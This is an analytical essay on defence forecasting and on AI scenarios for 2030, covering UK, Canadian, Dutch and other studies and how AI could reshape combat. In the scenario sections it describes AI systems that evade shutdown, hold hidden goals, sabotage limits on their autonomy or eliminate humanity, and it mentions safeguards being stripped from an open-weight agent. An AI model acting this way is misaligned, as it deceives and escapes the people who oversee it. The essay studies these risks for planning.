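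O'Hanlon's own review covers a wider range of technology and is less flattering. He was sceptical of the belief, held by many American strategists in the 1990s, that computing would bring a "revolution in military affairs". Some of them expected light vehicles travelling at 200 km/h to replace heavy tanks. In his book, O'Hanlon sorted 29 technologies by how much he expected them to change between 2000 and 2020. He reassessed each one in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant doing important things that had been impossible.

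| Forecast in 2000 | Number | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon concluded that the cautious forecast had generally held up, and 19 of the 29 ratings did stay the same. But none of the eight technologies rated "high" kept that rating. Seven, including chemical sensors, laser communications and biological weapons, improved less than O'Hanlon expected, and robotics improved more. A forecast of "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the 2018 ratings. O'Hanlon did better than that on the two most important technologies, computer hardware and software, but the method was poor at identifying which technologies would fall between those two and the moderate group.

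The marking is also subjective. O'Hanlon notes that infrared detectors had become up to 100 times more sensitive in twenty years, measured by pixels, but still rated that group of sensors "moderate" because no detector can make infrared light pass through water, soil or metal. The rating is fair if the question is whether soldiers can see through a wall, but a hundredfold gain is far more than a few tens of percent.

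O'Hanlon's reasoning from physics worked well for submarines. He pointed out that light and radio waves hardly penetrate beyond 100 to 200 metres of water and that sonar was a mature technology, which counted against some enthusiasts' claims that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it. By 2018 O'Hanlon thought submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was getting more sensitive.

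The forecast assessed 29 technologies one at a time, so it missed the effects of combining them. Small, cheap processors made drones and other robots far more capable, and the wars after 2001 gave the US military urgent reasons to use them. The forecast also missed the weaknesses that armed forces created by filling their equipment with computers. O'Hanlon now thinks this cyber vulnerability may be the most consequential development of the whole period.

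That helps explain why forecasts about computing are the most accurate in this research, even though the biggest surprises also came from computing. Accuracy studies can only score the forecasts people made. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies nobody predicted, and that missing one can be as serious as predicting one that never comes. The Council's 2012 hope for AI would score as true under their rules, but a defence ministry that relied on it would still have been badly unprepared for the AI of 2026.

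American defence reviews show the same problem outside technology. In earlier RAND research, Raphael Cohen scored 66 predictions from ten major post-Cold War reviews and found 40 correct and eight partly correct. Cohen and colleagues point out that the reviews still missed the September 11 attacks, the insurgency in Iraq, the Arab Spring and Russia's aggression in Ukraine.

They blame such failures on analysts who don't consider all the relevant factors together, and argue that ignorance of technology is rarely the cause. France in 1940 had arguably the best tank on the western front, and the US Army took excellent helicopters to Vietnam without a matching doctrine for fighting insurgents. These examples are good, but the remedy of considering every factor together is harder to test, because after any failure a critic can find one that the analysts left out. The RAND team itself tried to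 think broadly and still misjudged Europe.

Before writing *Global Trends 2030*, the National Intelligence Council also had academics review its four earlier reports. The reviewers wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. They also found that the reports usually got the direction of change right but tended to underestimate its speed. China, for example, had risen faster than each report had forecast. But seven of the ten ratings that O'Hanlon revised had been too optimistic, which is evidence against assuming that everything will happen faster than expected. A planner probably does better to expect surprises from cheap computing combined with something else, and slower progress in most new sensors and weapons.

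### The end of Global Trends

The Council can no longer easily repeat that exercise. In May 2025, Tulsi Gabbard dismissed the two officials who led it and began moving it from the CIA to her own office, as PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* reported. Three months later, she abolished the group that wrote *Global Trends*. According to Axios, her office had nearly 2,000 staff when she took over in February 2025 and would have about 1,300 after the August reorganisation.

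*Global Trends 2040*, from 2021, is the last edition the group published, because its draft of the 2025 edition never came out. ODNI objected that the draft ran counter to "all of the current President's national security priorities". That is a strange objection to a forecast, since a useful one may well show that a priority is mistaken. ODNI also complained about the draft's analytic standards, but outsiders can't judge that complaint without seeing the draft.

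In the same reorganisation, ODNI told the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm to invest in solutions to immediate problems instead of long-term concepts that might never be relevant. It reassigned the functions of several other offices it was closing or shrinking, including those that track cyber threats and weapons proliferation, but it named no successor for the futures group.

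## What do the newer AI scenarios for 2030 describe?

AI had only a small part in the studies of 2009 to 2020. Since 2023, governments and institutes have written scenarios for 2030 in which AI is the main subject. In June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science rated five scenarios from 1 to 5 on the same six uncertainties.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
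|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score isn't always desirable. A 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that anyone can afford their systems, including criminals. A 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The ends of each scale mark the lowest and highest outcomes that the analysts found plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems well beyond those of mid-2026.

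### War and rivalry in the UK scenarios

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 as computing power and specialised data run short. The United States keeps a narrow lead, but China gains ground because energy supply and factories matter more once companies compete on price. Armed forces rely on AI, including for drone warfare, and people still approve most of its actions. States often attack each other's networks, but cyber defences are strong enough to prevent a serious crisis.

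Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of what wide access would do, though adoption and cooperation also differ. In Open Frontier, open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, nearly match closed ones. Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe, which gives Beijing leverage over countries whose infrastructure runs on them. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and AI can run a hacking campaign for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

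Conflict in Open Frontier grows out of state cyberwarfare. AI-generated content has already caused several international incidents, and fighting in East Asia has cut the supply of chips. People remain in the loop, as they do in Slow Burn, but many target-selection processes now take seconds instead of hours, which leaves the officers who approve targets little time to disagree.

In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead. Dangerous incidents have pushed governments to agree on safety standards, including red lines that require a human in the loop for most military uses.

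This scenario is the most hopeful of the five, although its cooperation score of 5 is generous because the agreement is mainly among allies, such as the EU and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US). Other countries comply only in part, and suspicion is growing that some of them cheat. An unverifiable accusation of cheating would be an obvious way for a crisis to start, but the Office doesn't explore this possibility.

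In the Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies dominate. Countries such as the UK rely on foreign AI for both defence and productivity, and their access to the best systems can depend on whose side they take. People still have the final say on high-level strategic decisions but overrule the AI less and less. The scenario has a cooperation score of 1, which the Office defines as rivalry that drives fragmentation and conflict. But the narrative is mostly about jobs and does not describe a war or how armed forces use AI, so a defence ministry would have to add that part itself.

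In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems, while China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months late, and the public waits several months more. America's adversaries are developing drone swarms that fight without human intervention. People still approve the big decisions, but they almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand.

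The Office describes several ways war could start in Take-Off. An AI system might do something nobody intended, automated decisions might happen too fast for anyone to correct a misjudgement, or a state might blame the wrong country for a cyberattack. Even a small lead could let one side blind the other through its networks, so governments take reckless risks to avoid falling behind permanently. The leading AI system has picked up hidden goals during training. It controls critical systems and quietly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy.

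This makes Take-Off hard to use as a test of policies. It combines an arms race with an AI that works against its owners, and a policy that helps with one may not help with the other. For example, a treaty might slow the race without revealing the AI's goals.

### What changed from the 2023 set

GO-Science's 2023 scenarios separated the two dangers more clearly. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, people misused powerful open-source models or had accidents with them. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, society came to depend on closed systems, one of which may have become too general for anyone to test fully. The 2026 revision merged these two scenarios into Take-Off and changed several other scores.

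| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 3, use 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Capability 4 to 3, safety 5 to 4, use 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Access 1 to 2, safety 4 to 1, use 5 to 4, cooperation 2 to 1 |
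| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario |

(The Office's own comparison gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

The largest change is in Take-Off's safety score. The analysts gave the scenario a 4 in 2023, but they now think a 1 reflects its themes more accurately. The lower score seems right, because the scenario's leading system might be impossible to evaluate, and an AI that hides its goals would look safe until it acted.

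The Office lowered Open Frontier's capability score so that the scenario would represent a slowdown, but the AI in it still writes nearly all code. As the technology has advanced, the low end of the scale has come to represent more capable AI.

### Combinations missing from the UK set

The merger also removed the only scenario with both top capability and fully open access. In the new set, the only scenario with a 5 for distribution has a 1 for capability, and the others score 3 or less for distribution. The analysts reason that the most capable systems need so much data and computing power that a few companies will control them. That may well happen, but the Government Office for Science also cites an estimate that open-weight models currently match closed ones after about three months. The lag is around 18 months in Transformation Economy, and in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped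 releasing open models. None of the scenarios fully works out a future in which terrorists can freely download near-human AI.

The set also has no scenario that combines top capability with strong cooperation, although the Office itself notes that very capable AI "could also mobilise cooperation". Elsewhere, the document lists worldwide support for safety standards as an example of an unexpected shock that officials might test their plans against.

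Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5, although the Office accepts that capability and adoption could diverge. The bigger problem for a defence ministry is that each scenario has a single adoption score for the whole world. The narratives mention that countries which adopt AI faster gain military power, but the score can't show one armed force adopting quickly while its rival lags, a difference that could matter more in a war than the global average.

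Departments can adapt the set of scenarios, as the Department of Health and Social Care has done. Its analysts assumed that AI would be advanced and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If the Ministry of Defence did the same, it would leave out Open Frontier, which describes most fully what states and criminals do with widely available AI.

### Scenarios from Canada, the Netherlands and elsewhere

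Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading actors, which gives 30 possible scenarios. They then chose five, favouring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

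- **AI Stall:** progress nearly stops, but use spreads. Cheap autonomous weapons give weaker states and terrorists new options.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is close to human level. A sudden advance, such as a way to find an enemy's mobile nuclear weapons, could upset the balance of power.
- **Hypercompetition:** rival companies or states each control a superintelligence, and a misjudgement could start a catastrophic war.
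- **Hyperpower:** one company or state controls the only superintelligence and could use it to rule everyone else.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls the superintelligence, which removes humanity as an obstacle.

The organisers left out AI that only matches human ability because they thought many fast copies of it would soon produce something far smarter. They called controllable superintelligence highly unlikely but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. Participants worried that a rival might strike first, possibly with nuclear weapons, before the leader's advantage grew too large. Some thought that belief in such a lead could by itself cause a war.

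The participants debated the benefits of an American monopoly on superintelligence at length, but nobody identified any benefit of a Chinese one, which some called the worst thing that could happen. Their own loyalties seem to have affected these judgments, and officials in Beijing would presumably make the opposite ones.

*From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025), by the Dutch institute of international relations Clingendael, excludes human-level AI and extrapolates from narrower systems over three to five years. In a workshop, the researchers used two axes: whether the Netherlands and the EU have access to the latest AI, and how far AI spreads into everyday devices and tasks. They added the availability of open-source models to the resulting four quadrants. They published the three futures that differed most from the present, according to Clingendael's *Scenarios for the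 Next Three to Five Years*.

The first scenario opens with a drone attack on the port of Rotterdam. An algorithm keeps re-routing the drones around jamming, and they hit five container ships with explosives made from illegal fireworks. The police don't know who sent them. In the second, the United Arab Emirates unveils a cheap AI-enhanced beam weapon that disables missiles. Within weeks, China adapts the design and secretly passes it to Russia, making Ukraine's attack drones and missiles obsolete. That timeline is very fast for hardware that has to be built in quantity, though a software change could spread that quickly.

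In the third future, as Clingendael summarises it, the world has split into two blocs and the EU relies entirely on American or Chinese AI. The researchers assessed each future against six Dutch national security interests, from territory and physical safety to the international legal order. Clingendael's *From Foresight to Execution* rates the future with the Rotterdam attack as a medium risk and the future in which the EU depends on foreign AI as severe for all six interests. That ranking is debatable, but it draws attention to the danger of dependence even without an attack.

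*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how few actors control it, and range from a plateau to a rapid take-off driven by self-improving AI. One ending of the plateau scenario shows how much harm fairly modest AI could do. A company releases an open-weight agent with safeguards, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed them. The resulting attacks are often crude, but numerous enough to overwhelm small firms and local governments. Major powers ignore the attacks when the victims are in rival countries. Eventually the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

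*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is instead a single dated story, much of it told month by month, with two endings. AI agents take over the work of AI research during 2027, China steals an American model, and the race between the two countries leads either to human extinction or to a late slowdown that keeps people in control. The specific dates make the story easier to check against events than most of these exercises, but also easy to mistake for a firm prediction. Even at publication, the writers' median estimates were somewhat later than 2027. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their earlier model had, and during 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again.

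These authors broadly agree that widely available AI brings crime, terrorism and hacking, while concentrated AI brings dependence and, if it is highly capable, arms races. Like the older studies, though, the newer ones are not independent of each other. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' study, and Özcan and colleagues used morphological analysis, as the UK did.

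### A French survey of expectations

*2030* (Hiliquin and Perchoc, 2026) reports a survey of what people expect, a question scenario writers usually avoid asking. The survey covered the network of IRSEM Europe, the Brussels branch of the French defence ministry's strategic research institute. Between 20 November 2025 and 6 January 2026, Hiliquin and Perchoc invited 617 researchers, officials and military personnel, and 269 replied. The completion rate was only 70%.

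War between states worried the respondents most, with 84% rating it a high or critical risk by 2030. For cyber threats to infrastructure, the share was 70%. Hiliquin and Perchoc report 37% for AI and disinformation, which shared a single entry. However, in one place they also give 42% for interstate war, half of the 84%, so the 37% may cover only one of the two ratings.

Asked an open question about underestimated dangers, respondents named AI most often. They mentioned drones, deepfakes, sabotage of infrastructure and machines that make their own decisions. A person can rank war first and still think that colleagues pay too little attention to AI. Respondents came from one institute's contacts, and the published results don't separate soldiers from academics. The survey shows what people close to French defence policy worry about, but it is weak evidence of how likely those threats are.

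### The slow scenarios against late 2026

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are meant to describe the least capable AI plausible in 2030, but by autumn 2026 AI had already exceeded part of that description. In both scenarios, AI systems "remain limited at producing novel insights". In September 2026, however, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies.

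Other results don't depend on that dispute. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, as Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that month, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

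The analysts could reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train AI on it with reliable feedback, and the slow scenarios already have AI beating experts in such "verifiable" fields. This defence is reasonable only up to a point, because the slow scenarios' examples are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, while mathematics appears on the list for Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Checking a proof is also much easier than thinking of one. It would be more accurate to say that AI produces novel insights in mathematics and computer science, and that it is much less clear whether it can do so in strategy or diplomacy.

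Other parts of the slow scenarios fit late 2026 fairly well. In these scenarios, robots handle repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. AI in the scenarios also speeds up AI research without fully automating it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

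In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. The *Remote Labor Index* tests this fairly directly by measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3%. That is still less than half, but a gain of nearly 39 percentage points in about a year shows little sign of a slowdown.

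The Government Office for Science also cites a measure from the research group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Elsewhere the Office cites a doubling time of seven months, which would have put the February 2026 figure at about 40 minutes.

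In the middle scenarios, AI completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The length of software tasks AI can complete would grow from 12 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, by early 2027 at the faster rate and by spring 2028 at the slower one. The Office rightly warns that such tests don't measure messier kinds of work, and success half the time is a low standard for military use.

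Özcan and colleagues' plateau scenario has fared worse. In it, progress flattens by late 2026 as data and investment run out, and general-purpose agents still struggle with long tasks. The Canadian stall scenario, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, is harder to refute because its starting point has moved. In one table, AI in 2030 resembles that of 2025, but in the narrative it is only slightly ahead of AI in 2026. Moving the starting point forward each year would keep any stall scenario from being refuted.

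Slow adoption of AI is still much more plausible than slow progress in the technology. The Government Office for Science cites figures showing that only about a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Slow Burn could therefore still describe cautious institutions well, including armed forces, even if it proves wrong about the technology.

### When human-level AI might arrive

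Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder and an expert the UK team consulted, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

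In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), by contrast, the researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040.

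Legg and Erdil could both be right. AI might match a typical person at most mental tasks in 2027, while many jobs still can't be fully automated for another decade. That would look more like Augmented Growth than Take-Off. Patel's forecast is much closer to Take-Off, in which AI surpasses human experts in 2029.

A lot depends on whether AI speeds up its own development, and the evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October the company reported no significant acceleration in its progress. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise caution about timelines from AI companies, which may gain from exaggerating. Their caution applies to Hassabis and Legg, though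 not obviously to Patel.

Forecasts like these can help a ministry decide how much effort to spend on the Take-Off scenario. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that it would be irresponsible for governments not to prepare for even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years. Erdil, the most sceptical of these forecasters, gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029.

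## How could AI change combat by 2030?

The newer scenarios give AI a large military role but rarely explain how drone swarms or automated hacking would help one side win. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), published by RAND in January 2026, addresses that question. It divides war into four "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues examine how AI would shift each one, and call their answers preliminary. They advise the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience. That would be a big change for a force that has long relied on small numbers of excellent weapons.

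### Quantity against quality

An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million, and for decades the Pentagon accepted such prices because it expected better aircraft to defeat more numerous ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises two reasons RAND's researchers think AI weakens the case for this approach. First, cheap one-way attack drones can now hit targets with an accuracy that once required an expensive cruise missile, a development the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls "precise mass". Second, an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years and test it occasionally, much as it does with missiles.

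The case for numbers relies on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In his model, two forces shoot at each other, and each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate, which represents its quality. If A and B are the numbers left on each side, and a and b are their qualities, then A falls at the rate b × B and B falls at the rate a × A. The quantity aA² − bB² therefore stays constant, so the side with the larger value of quality times number squared wins. Number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

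Suppose 100 costly systems of quality 4 fight 300 cheap ones of quality 1. The costly side has a strength of 4 × 100² = 40,000, and the cheap side has 300² = 90,000. The cheap side wins with √50,000, or about 224, of its systems left, so it loses about 76 while destroying 100. The costly systems would need a quality of 9 to draw.

Burdette and colleagues found that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. A threefold advantage in numbers would have been enough to offset that difference. They suspect that a nine-to-one advantage in lethality is about the most any side can achieve against a sophisticated enemy.

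They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If the J-20 were nine times as lethal, its opponent would need three robots to match each J-20, and the three would cost about 64% as much as the J-20. In the past, the side that relied on greater numbers usually had to spend more in total to make up for its lower quality.

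That saving could easily disappear. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the US think tank CSIS, finds that autonomous aircraft could be a more affordable alternative to crewed fighters but also warns about their cost. As US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall expected the service's first robotic wingmen to cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35. At the higher estimate, three would cost as much as one F-35. RAND's researchers also see a risk of rising costs and urge the Pentagon not to load each robot with expensive features.

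The square law also assumes that every unit can shoot at any enemy unit, switches to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and keeps up the same rate until one side has nothing left. It assumes that nobody retreats, hides, runs out of ammunition or sends reinforcements, and changing just one of these assumptions can change the predicted winner.

| Change to the example | Strength of the 100 costly systems | Strength of the 300 cheap systems | Result |
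|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 90,000 | Cheap side wins with about 224 left |
| The costly side destroys 100 cheap systems before they come within range | 40,000 | 40,000 | Draw |
| Jamming cuts the cheap side's quality to a third | 40,000 | 30,000 | Costly side wins with 50 left |
| Units fight a series of one-on-one duels | 400 | 300 | Costly side wins with 25 left |

The last row uses Lanchester's linear law, in which strength is quality times number, rather than quality times number squared. It applies when only a few units can fight at once, or when both sides fire blindly into an area.

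Lanchester's square law fits one-way drones badly. As *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out, Lanchester's equations assume continuous fire, but a drone that explodes on its target attacks only once. If 300 drones each have a 20% chance of hitting, they score about 60 hits, and 600 score about 120. Numbers still help, though much less than under the square law. The main reason to doubt RAND's judgement is that cheap systems may not reach the enemy in working order often enough for their numbers to matter.

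### AI-guided drones in recent wars

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. But it also found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, never reached their targets. An army can accept that failure rate when each drone costs a few hundred dollars.

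Jamming causes many of the drone failures. After a visit to Ukraine, the defence analyst Paul Scharre reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones there in 2024 were remotely piloted and depended completely on their radio link. The link is usually weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or hills and approaches jammers that protect the target.

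AI guidance takes over for that last stretch. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen, and software follows it in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. In an essay, Scharre (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that use this guidance under jamming, and others that navigate without GPS.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs about seven drones per hit on average, and 15 to be 90% sure of at least one hit. At 75%, it needs only two for the same certainty. The real difference in drones needed is probably larger, because a jammer that stops one manually flown drone is likely to stop the next.

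These rates may be unreliable because they come from wartime experience rather than a controlled trial. Crews may save their AI-guided drones for clear targets in good weather, which would raise their hit rate. The rates also count hits rather than kills, and Watling and Reynolds found that most drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them.

AI-guided drones were also rare. According to Bondar, Ukraine bought about 10,000 in 2024, or about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it bought that year. In July 2025, the drone-software company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, but Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. Cheap, manually flown drones had done most of the damage up to then, which is good evidence for RAND's view of numbers but much weaker evidence about AI.

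Both armies also avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. These drones need no radio link, but the cable limits their range and can snag. AI would have a clearer advantage if one person could direct many drones at once, which is awkward when each drone trails a cable.

Cheap drones help weaker states in other wars as well. Scharre calls the 2026 conflict with Iran America's first taste of a new era, in which smaller states and armed groups can use affordable drones and AI against a much richer opponent. RAND's *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the United States could use large numbers of cheap drones to deter or defeat a major power whose forces outnumber its own. Both claims can't hold equally against China, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones. If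 numbers decide the fight, the advantage goes to whoever can replace losses fastest. *The Character of Future War to 2030* (2024), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, another US think tank, forecasts war on a scale that requires a country to mobilise its whole society.

### Hiding against finding

AI can search satellite images, radio intercepts and radar returns much faster than human analysts, but armies may still be able to hide from it. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran, with AI tools helping to combine intelligence and rank targets. That total shows how fast a force can process targets, but it is little evidence of how well AI finds hidden ones, because many targets in an air campaign are buildings and bases that can't move.

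Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because the side trying to hide can use AI too. One of those colleagues, Edward Geist, proposed "fog of war machines" in a 2019 War on the Rocks article with Marjory Blumenthal. These automated deception planners could direct decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate false radio traffic, and occasionally reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

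Suppose, as a hypothetical example of how decoys work, that an army has 20 real missile launchers and 180 decoys, and the enemy's software flags 90% of the real launchers and wrongly flags 10% of the decoys. It flags 18 of each, so half of the enemy's missiles hit decoys. With 1,980 decoys, it flags 18 real launchers and 198 decoys, and only one missile in twelve hits a real launcher. If the enemy then cuts its error rate on decoys from 10% to 1%, about half of its missiles hit real launchers again. Which side gains the advantage depends on whether it is cheaper to make more decoys or to build better sensors.

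RAND also offers a weak mathematical argument that forces will still be able to hide. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", meaning that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. According to ScienceBlog, this means no amount of processing power guarantees an answer soon enough to be useful. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and engineers handle many such problems well with approximate methods, including tracking several aircraft with several radars. RAND's much stronger argument is that even a superintelligent system can't analyse information it doesn't have.

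The war in Ukraine provides some support for this. In 2022, the Washington Post reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden copies of American rocket launchers. Two years later, Ukrainian troops surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region, although both sides had drones and satellite images. Still, any deception is risky. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, gives the example of Germany's attack on France in 1940. If the French and British had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. AI might identify the best gamble available, but that plan could still fail.

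RAND's judgement could be wrong because deception is harder to sustain than to start. A wooden decoy launcher may look real in overhead images, but it gives off no engine heat, sends no radio signals and never drives away to reload. A decoy that imitates all of these costs much more. Cheap drones also let the searching side go back for a closer look. Near the front line in Ukraine, drones watch the ground so constantly that it is difficult to move vehicles in daylight. An army might hide a few valuable weapons, or the start of an offensive, but would have much more trouble hiding the trucks that supply a brigade every day.

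Like the enemy it is trying to deceive, the deception planner has incomplete information. To choose a good decoy, it has to know which sensors the enemy has and how the enemy's software interprets their data, and the enemy will try to keep both secret. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) describes this as a contest in which each side tries to defeat the other's analytics. Neither side has an obvious permanent lead. In 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project similarly forecast that the battlefield would become increasingly transparent, but that this transparency would remain imperfect enough to exploit.

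### Centralised against decentralised command

Burdette and colleagues think armies will keep mission command, the existing compromise in which senior leaders set the objective and local units decide how to reach it. They do not expect armies to adopt either of the extremes that AI could allow, in which a headquarters with very capable software directs every unit itself, or each platoon and drone carries enough software to act alone.

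In their view, commanders lack information more than they lack thinking capacity. A platoon may see that a bridge is undefended, while its headquarters knows that enemy reserves are waiting on the other side. Better software would help each reason about what it knows, but neither would learn what the other knows unless they could communicate.

Whether AI centralises command or shifts decisions to local units depends heavily on communications. With an excellent network, headquarters sees the platoon's drone video immediately, which removes much of the difference between what the two know. A general who can watch a squad live, with an AI system suggesting its next move, will be tempted to command it directly. Without a network, local units have to act on old orders, regardless of doctrine.

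Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations, which seems the safer assumption. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, argue for smaller staffs supported by AI agents, partly because large headquarters are easy to find and attack. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the US military, so the enthusiasm for agents is unsurprising. But the point about vulnerability has independent support, since Ukraine has repeatedly hit Russian command posts with rockets.

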